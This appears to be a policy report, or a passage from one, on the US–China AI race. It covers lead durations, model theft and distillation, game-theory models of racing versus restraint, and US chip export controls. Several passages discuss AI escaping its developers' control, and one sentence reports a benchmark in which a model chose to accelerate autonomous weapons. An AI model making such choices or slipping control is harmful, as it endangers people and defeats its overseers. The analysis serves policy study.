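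So a temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader does something decisive inside the six-month window or prevents the follower from accelerating in the same way. Restricting the follower's access to chips is the obvious peaceful way to prevent this. If a shortage of compute meant that AI only doubled the follower's pace, the follower would not reach the leader's month-12 level until month 24, and it would keep falling further behind. A government that believes the winner-take-all argument therefore has a reason to restrict its rival's chips even if its own lead is small, and the rival has a reason to see those restrictions as an attempt to weaken it permanently.

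The same arithmetic can be used to check the claims about acceleration. If American laboratories had doubled their pace while Chinese ones had not, the Chinese lag would have grown by about half a month every month. The published counts for 2026 do not show that growth, though an acceleration inside the laboratories could take some time to appear in them.

### Copying the leader

A country that is behind could catch up at once by stealing the leader's model, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited a five-level security scale whose top level means resisting the top-priority operations of the best-resourced states. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubted that quick fixes could bring them to level four or five within months. The first Soviet atomic bomb is a precedent, since it closely followed an American design that spies had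 passed to Moscow.

Distillation is slower than espionage, but it requires only access to the leader's products. It is one reason why catching up costs less than advancing the frontier. Followers can also build on open-weight models. Chinese laboratories cannot download the best American models, but any country can download open-weight models that are a few months behind. An American leader would therefore have to stay ahead of many followers, not just China.

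The leader can respond by keeping its best models for internal use, which would stop distillation but lose sales. It can also hide its methods, as at least one laboratory already does. Anthropic described its redactions as an effort to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

A stolen model also goes out of date. If AI progress were three times as fast as before, a copy would fall as far behind in one month as it previously would have in three, unless the thief had the chips and skill to improve it. AI might eventually make laboratories much harder to break into, but it also helps thieves, and nobody yet knows which effect will be larger. Repeated theft would keep a lead short, but a single theft would do much less and would leave the follower still short of compute.

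### Factories and warheads

A country needs more than a better model to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest imagining AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. The advantage may depend on the distance between rivals, so that a country at level 30 could overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. This is at least as plausible as what people who expect a winner-take-all race tend to assume, which is that reaching a certain level gives a country power over every rival below it, even one just a level behind.

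Six months is also a short time in which to run experiments and build things. Automated researchers still have to run experiments, and a thousand of them sharing the same chips will spend much of their time waiting. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that brilliant ideas also have to get through procurement and production. A chip factory or a submarine takes years to build. Aschenbrenner's comparison with 1991 supports the argument less than it seems to, because the coalition beat Iraq with aircraft, sensors and guided bombs that its members had spent decades developing, buying and training with.

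People who think the first country would stay ahead have two good replies. Better algorithms get more from existing chips, so research could accelerate for some time without new factories. AI could also speed up physical technology. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

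Even if technology advanced ten times as fast as before, a six-month lead would amount to only five years of progress at the old pace. That would be a formidable advantage in a conventional war, but it might not be nearly enough against a nuclear power.

China has several hundred nuclear warheads, and a country that led in AI and wanted to dictate terms to China would have to be confident of destroying or intercepting nearly all of them. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could make this possible by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that a rival could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues think the outcome is very hard to predict, and compare trying to predict it to gorillas trying to work out how humans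 might defeat them.

The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be confident, but it does not show that a disarming strike is possible, let alone within months. Tracking submarines requires sensors in the sea, and missile defence requires interceptors, so limits on production would constrain both. A cyberattack on the systems that transmit launch orders would avoid those limits, which makes it the most worrying option over a short period. But the attacker could not rehearse it on the real target and would risk losing cities to retaliation if it failed.

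Nuclear weapons do not protect a country from economic decline. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed. The country leading in AI could therefore leave its rival's arsenal alone and try to outgrow the rival economically.

### Does power follow invention or use?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers the best historical reason to doubt that being first would bring economic dominance. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, and arrive over decades as firms throughout the economy learn to use them. The country that spreads the technology most widely benefits most, and it may not be the country that invented it. Ding attributes much of the difference to education and training that produce large numbers of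 ordinary engineers, rather than a few brilliant ones. His argument challenges a common account of rising powers, in which a country gets ahead by dominating new industries early and collecting the profits.

Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery for many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the third, in the late twentieth century, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did. American firms put computers to use more widely, and American universities trained far more software engineers.

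If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead in models matters little, and the AI Plus plan is right to focus on spreading AI through the economy. China may not succeed, though. Ding has argued that it is much better at producing research than at spreading technology through its economy, although its heavy use of factory robots partly contradicts this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue from the history of general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On such a view, an army's strength depends mainly on having many of the weapons that matter most, such as drones, and acquiring them takes time.

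AI may spread differently from the technologies in Ding's cases. People had to learn how to use earlier technologies before they could spread, whereas an AI agent can rewrite a company's software or teach new users how to use it. A sufficiently capable AI could also do the work of the engineers whose scarcity decided those cases. AI gained hundreds of millions of users in China within three years of ChatGPT's release.

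People can use AI without reorganising their work around it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) says that even an intelligence explosion could take far longer to transform daily life than to transform the laboratories. Companies would have to redesign their work, and employees would have to decide when to trust systems that keep changing. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas warned that political, economic and legal institutions were not designed to absorb AI this quickly.

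Three cases are also a small sample, and none involved a technology that could do research by itself. Ding's theory is a good guide to which economy will be stronger in 2045, but it is less useful for assessing a sudden attack in the first six months, because a country can carry out sabotage without its whole economy adopting the technology.

### Would the leader use its advantage?

A leader able to stop its rival would still have to decide to do it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, a lead eight times as long as the one in the example. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but the government did not start one, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb. American planners had few weapons at first and feared that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe. A superintelligence might give the leader quieter methods than bombing, such as disabling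 the rival's computers, which would make the decision easier. The follower would also see its chance to act running out and might strike first.

Any American lead is divided among competing companies. To use it against China, the US government would have to take control of the best model or persuade its owner to cooperate, and would probably have to pool chips from several firms. This would use up part of the six months.

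The leader would also have to control its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only while someone there controls the systems that provide it. An intelligence explosion would leave little time to test each new generation of AI before it helped to build the next. The faster the leader moved to use its lead while it lasted, the greater the risk that neither country would control the resulting AI.

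## When racing pays and when cooperation does: the formal models

If the winner of a race might lose control of its own AI, both countries could end up worse off than if neither had raced. They might race anyway, because each government's best choice can depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, shows the problem in a payoff table, which lists what each side gets from every combination of choices.

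Suppose the United States and China can each race to superintelligence or hold back. Both value winning at 10, losing at 2 and a disaster, such as loss of control, at 0. If both hold back, neither pulls ahead and each gets 6. The chance of disaster is 20% if one country races and 30% if both do. A country that races alone wins unless disaster strikes, so racing alone is worth 80% of 10, or 8. The country that held back gets 80% of 2, or 1.6. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which would be worth 6 on average, but the 30% chance of disaster cuts this to 4.2. The numbers are only illustrative. In each cell of the payoff table, the American payoff comes first.

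| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 1.6, 8 |
| United States races | 8, 1.6 | 4.2, 4.2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4.2 by racing and 1.6 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same goes for China. So both race and get 4.2, although both would get 6 if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines as a game in which defecting (here, racing) is best whatever the other side does. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

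*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, states care more about being ahead of their rival than about absolute safety, because defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a later one. If safety work slows progress, each state cuts it to the minimum.

### How beliefs change the game

The same two choices produce a different game if the governments hold different beliefs about the danger or the prize. Each row below changes only what its first column mentions.

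| Beliefs | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 6 | 8 | 1.6 | 4.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Disaster risk of 50% if one races, 60% if both do | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2.4 | Stag hunt |
| Winning worth 7, losing worth 5 | 6 | 5.6 | 4 | 4.2 | Stag hunt |
| Disaster risk of 80% if both race | 6 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Chicken |

A stag hunt, or trust dilemma, is named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, but only if the other does too. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In one, both countries hold back, and in the other, both race. Two governments that would rather not race can therefore end up racing because each fears the other will. With the higher disaster risks in the table, a government does better by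 holding back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 58%. With the smaller prize, a one-in-three chance is enough.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. A government in this position gains by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what, but if both governments commit to racing, both get the worst outcome. AI could fit this model if both governments racing were much more dangerous than one racing alone, either because it led to war or because each side dropped its safety tests to keep up.

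*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as a game of chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate autonomous weapons, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them.

Much of the disagreement over which game describes the AI race comes from different estimates of how dangerous racing is and how much winning is worth. If the payoff from winning is 10, a government whose rival holds back no longer wants to race once it puts the risk of racing alone above 40%.

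### How much safety a leader can afford

A real developer can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) includes this choice in its model, which later work often starts from.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

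Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of just under s − Δ, which is also what the follower would gain on average by undercutting the leader. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s. So the follower undercuts unless

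s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s.

Subtracting s from both sides leaves −Δ ≤ −es, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than 0.2 without being undercut, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If it chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it would prefer an almost 30% chance of success to a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. With enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. The follower has no reason to undercut this, because doing so would give it an expected payoff of slightly less than 0.2, while letting the leader win gives it half of 0.4, or 0.2.

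In this model, halving enmity raises the leader's safety level as much as doubling its lead does. People who want the United States to stay far ahead and people who want better relations with China can therefore both cite it. But a policy that widens the lead doesn't improve safety if it raises enmity in the same proportion. For example, if chip controls doubled the American lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.2.

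For their other results, Armstrong and colleagues let capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more winning depends on skill and the less on skimping on safety. Their formulas give these disaster risks for µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
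| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, adding teams usually increases the danger. So does letting teams know each other's capability, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. And when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team rarely beats many others.

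The real contest has more than two teams because American companies also compete with each other. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of them could reach the frontier.

How safe the leader can be without falling behind depends on how much safety it would gain by giving up some of its lead, and nobody has measured that. So a lag of 93 days between the best Chinese and American models cannot be converted into a value of Δ. Three months would be plenty if a few weeks of extra testing removed most of the danger, but almost nothing if making superintelligence safe takes ten years.

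### When holding back serves a country's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that they think advocates of racing have in mind. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, holding back alone 0 and a mutual race 2, which makes a prisoner's dilemma. They then revise three of the numbers:

- A mutual race falls from 2 to 1, because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. If AI develops twice as fast, for example, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety research.
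- Racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI might not come to dominate the others.
- Mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce both the dangers of AI and the risk of war.

The result is a stag hunt, mostly because restraint is now worth more. With only the other two revisions, racing would still be better against a rival that races and no worse against one that holds back. The argument therefore depends on believing that the two governments could cooperate and would gain a lot from it, which advocates of racing doubt.

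Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. They also note that human extinction may be far worse than domination by a rival. If a mutual race were worse than holding back alone, restraint would be better even against a rival that races.

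*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) arrives at the same game but accepts the premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. It argues that, if both are true, the race brings three dangers.

The first is war. If an American project could end China's ability to defend itself, Chinese leaders would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Chinese spies might steal the technology, which would let China keep pace. If secrecy stopped them, an attack would become more tempting. China might wait if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country had time to spare for safety.

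The second danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its makers. A lasting military advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would make the system harder to control. The last danger is concentration of power. The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

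Katzke and Futerman therefore value mutual restraint at 10 for each side, racing alone at 2, holding back alone at 0 and a mutual race at 1. On these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine. This is why they think an agreement could work even if inspectors could not catch every violation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end with payoffs that would require a chance above one in three, but they warn that only the order of their numbers means much. The order alone is not enough to work out how much trust a government needs before holding back.

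Katzke and Futerman go too far when they suggest that two governments could trust each other once each had shown that it was rational, because in a stag hunt a rational government that expects its rival to race will race too. The danger to democracy also matters less to Chinese leaders, although they might well fear whoever ran such a system. Katzke and Futerman accept that their argument has little force against a government that seeks only a general lead in technology.

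One of their own examples shows when racing could still be rational. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build it, despite the danger to humanity. If an agreement cut the chance of China building it to less than 10%, the same government would hold back. Its decision depends on what it thinks China would do if the United States stopped, so the evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence matters a great deal.

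### How bad a disaster would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when a moratorium would suit both countries without any appeal to the common good. In their model, a state that races runs a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, and a state that pauses runs none. They measure the cost of a disaster in multiples of the value of a safe victory, so a cost of 2 means that a disaster is twice as bad as victory is good. For two equally advanced states, their formulas give these ranges:

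| Assumptions | Both race | Stag hunt | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes it easier for the two states to pause. If one state leads by 0.2 under the assumptions in the first row, it pauses once the cost exceeds about 1.4, but the follower keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, a cautious leader faces a follower that takes risks to overtake it.

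These results support a moratorium less strongly than they seem to. In the equations, pausing means taking full precautions, and a state that pauses can still win. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so the model is closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban.

The 15% risk is also a rough guess. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those percentages don't estimate the risk itself. With a risk of 5%, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

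The choice between racing and cooperating depends on how bad the two governments think a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived severity has been rising, and they cite warnings from experts, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and new government safety institutes. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of this evidence is Western, and little of it shows what Trump or Xi believes. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it.

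### When each side can respond

A country in a real race can watch its rival and change its pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can do this, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

In their model, safety advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the top speed of development. When the most capable AI gets ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which firms that are level advance only as fast as safety does. They combine the dangers of a long race into a single rate of risk, which determines what can last:

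- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and the safe speed is half the top speed, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the safe speed were nine-tenths of the top speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a much smaller danger would sustain pacing. Patience also helps sustain it, because a patient firm gives more weight to dangers later in a race. Each firm holds back because it expects that if it cheats, the other will start racing. In the middle range, though, both firms can also get stuck in a race that neither likes.

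When one firm is ahead, the follower races while the leader eventually waits for it to catch up, unless safety is so far behind that waiting is not worth it. An American president who followed the leader's strategy would have to let China close the gap, which would be very hard to defend in Congress.

Pacing is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival sees the new model and responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay before the rival sees the model is short enough. At high levels it survives any delay, since racing is too dangerous even for a firm whose cheating goes unnoticed at first.

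This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what others do, so knowing that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to cut corners. When the two sides can respond, the same knowledge lets each punish cheating. So openness about capabilities is more likely to help if the two governments have already agreed on limits.

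Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have built related models. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* includes what states gain from AI during the race and their beliefs about costs and timing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding shared risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

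### Where the models fall short

None of these models includes domestic politics, such as Congress, the Politburo or elections. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also plays a four-year game for power at home, which can reward choices that harm the country in the long run. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, such a president is an impatient player. The companies also have their own payoffs. Some executives promote the race, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms.

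Washington has not acted like a single player either. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration has talked of winning the race while repeatedly loosening its controls on chip sales to China.

The payoffs are just as uncertain, since they depend on values as well as facts. During the Cold War, some Americans said "Better dead than Red". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, took the opposite view about the first atomic test, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Analysts can use a model to work out what follows from either view, but not to decide which view is right.

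Most of the models also assume that the two sides are alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two identical players whose knowledge of safety improves at the same fixed rate. If the two governments disagree about the danger, caution on one side is not enough to prevent a race. Suppose officials in Washington put the risk of disaster at 50% or 60%, as in the first stag hunt above, while officials in Beijing still believe the starting numbers. China would then race whatever the United States did, and the United States would do best to race too, for a payoff of 2.4 instead of 1. The same would happen with the roles reversed. The two governments could race even if both saw the danger, if each doubted that the other saw it or doubted its own ability to detect cheating in time.

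## How chip export controls work and what they have done

Export controls are the main way the United States tries to slow Chinese AI, and chips are their main target. An exporter needs a licence to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese customer. Licences come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issued the October 2022 rules. The bureau applies a "presumption of denial" to some chips, meaning it nearly always refuses, and decides case by case on others.

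### Which chips, memory and machines need a licence

The rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

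The first rules covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links on its best chips and kept selling them to China under new names, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, it also began to require licences for sales to any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits. It was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which made it good at running trained models.

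Memory matters because an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The best chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. The controls also cover machines for making advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to Chinese factories. So SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which costs more and ruins more chips.

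American export controls apply to factories in Taiwan too, because the controls cover foreign goods that depend on American technology. TSMC uses American tools and software, so it needs the US government's permission to make advanced AI chips for a Chinese customer.

The table uses the manufacturers' figures for Nvidia and AMD chips and outside estimates for Huawei's.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | Position in China |
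|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licensed sales since 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 2,500 | 40,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | about 12,500 | 3,200 | Domestic product |

### From a near-ban to the H200

President Biden's last major chip rule, in January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system and controlled the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). According to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), the administration also banned exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again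 a few months later, and announced in December that it would permit exports of the far more powerful H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. It moved chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both limits sit just above the MI325X, so the bureau seems to have drawn them around particular products. The seller must also certify that:

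- exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's shipments to American customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment in the United States.

The testing brings chips from Taiwan onto American soil, where the Treasury can collect a 25% tariff before they go on to China.

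Critics doubt that anyone can enforce these promises. Khawam cites a warning from Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, that buyers could redirect chips once the chips were in China. One likely buyer, Tencent, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

It is also unclear who makes the decisions. The bureau consults other agencies on licences. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But when the bureau tightened the rules in November 2026, it unusually stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary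 Scott Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, but played them down after the Shenzhen summit.

### Why China bought so few H200s

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the bureau approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Every entry in the records was labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

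In November, Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By early December, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

Khawam's account suggests that China still needs American chips. Chinese developers were short of compute and wanted millions of chips. Officials in Beijing told them to pause their orders, then reportedly approved some purchases on condition that the companies also bought domestic chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get something better. Chinese companies could also rent more advanced chips abroad, which made the H200 less attractive.

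Nvidia can afford to lose these sales. Faisal reports that it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. That is about 2% of the $115.8 billion total given in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter.

### Smuggling and stockpiles

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Smugglers typically buy servers through a company in a third country and then send them on to China. Nobody knows how many get through, but the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred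 thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000.

Senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief, about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and about a relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives, whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied giving her sensitive information or believing that Megaspeed was diverting chips. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed restrictions on seven Asian firms in November while federal investigators looked into rerouted chips. Nvidia has since said it will require many cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors.

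Chinese companies also stocked up on chips while they were still legal. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underlying its R1, describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which the United States banned in October 2023. Huawei obtained parts as well as finished chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that ended up with Huawei, apparently without knowing the real customer. Huawei's 910C chip needs two dies, so these would be enough for roughly a million chips at most. Stockpiles only delay the effect of export controls, because the chips age and the buyer cannot replace them.

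### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without the chips ever entering China. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 guidance that the controls already applied to chips bought by the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies (summarised in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). But a local company could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese developers.

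The rule of 19 November 2026 targets this arrangement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. "Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 300 Blackwell chips. DeepSeek's cluster of H800s had a TPP of about 32 million. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the work across several sites.

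Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American companies. Enforcement depends on providers knowing who their customers are. A developer could conceal its identity by using a shell company, or split its work among unconnected providers, although training one large model across them would be slow.

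The clearest evidence that rented chips matter is a forecast by Moonshot, Kimi's developer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. Moonshot might exaggerate if it wanted Beijing's help. Still, a doubling would be a much larger setback than any the earlier controls visibly caused.

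### Distillation

Distillation is another way around the chip controls. A developer that trains its model on an American model's answers needs less compute, and the chip rules do not apply to those answers. The American company's terms of service may forbid this, but they are difficult to enforce against customers who use false names or intermediaries.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller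 ones, but the dispute is about permission and scale.

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders cannot settle this without training records. If the official is right, the chip controls would need to be paired with strict limits on access to American models. Otherwise, Chinese developers could keep benefiting indirectly from American chips by distilling models trained on them.

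### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Chinese output differ widely. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. In raw operations, 600,000 of these chips would equal about 470,000 H200s. Khawam gives a similar figure for all Chinese factories together. The January rule's cap would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents, about twice that number, so buying up to the cap would have tripled China's supply of new chips for the year.

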